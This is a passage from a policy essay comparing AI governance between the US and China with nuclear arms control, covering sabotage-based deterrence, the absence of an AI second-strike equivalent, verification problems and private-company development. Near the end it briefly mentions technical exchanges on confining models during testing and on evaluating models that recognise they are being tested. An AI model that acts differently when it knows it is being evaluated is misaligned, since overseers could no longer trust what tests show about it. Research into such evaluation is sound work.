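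MAIM also does badly under the narrow definition of stability. Sabotage would have to come before a breakthrough that outsiders might misjudge, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an actual attack. A government that feared sabotage would have reason to hide its project or finish it sooner, and its rival would then have reason to strike earlier. Schelling described the same problem with vulnerable missiles. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) argues that when states protect a new technology with secrecy, they also make it hard to judge who is ahead, which would make mistakes more likely.

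### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The most important difference is that AI has no agreed equivalent of a second strike. A country can deter a rival with thousands of missiles if a few of its own would survive a first strike, so unequal nuclear arsenals can be stable. Nobody has identified a level of AI capability that would similarly be enough against a rival with better AI. A model five months behind the best one might be good enough to defend a country's computer networks, or it might be useless, depending on what the better model could do. The US and China therefore have no obvious point at which to set a limit, and near-parity may not make either feel safe.

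For now, China's nuclear weapons may provide some of this security, because an American lead in AI would not make it safe to attack a country that could still retaliate. That would change if AI helped the United States find China's mobile missiles and submarines.

AI is also much harder to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can yet show as conclusively what a trained model might do. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center, but the same chips can run a hospital's software or a weapons program. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes, which no treaty can count the way it counts missiles.

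Governments built the nuclear weapons that they later agreed to limit, but private companies build most advanced AI. Washington and Beijing would have to make any limit binding on those companies, and neither could recall a model that people had already downloaded. Perry World House argues that analysts often overstate such obstacles, because militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date as quickly as the models do, and because commercial testing standards are already partly public. This argument is convincing for agreements on military uses of AI, but less so for limits on the models themselves, which companies can release to millions of people at once.

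James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at a Brookings event in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the United States and China perceive the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges instead, for example on how to confine a model during testing or how to evaluate one that recognizes it is being tested.

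Such exchanges would require some trust but not parity. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety. It found that more complex safety technologies needed closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Fears of this kind of exposure ended the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s.
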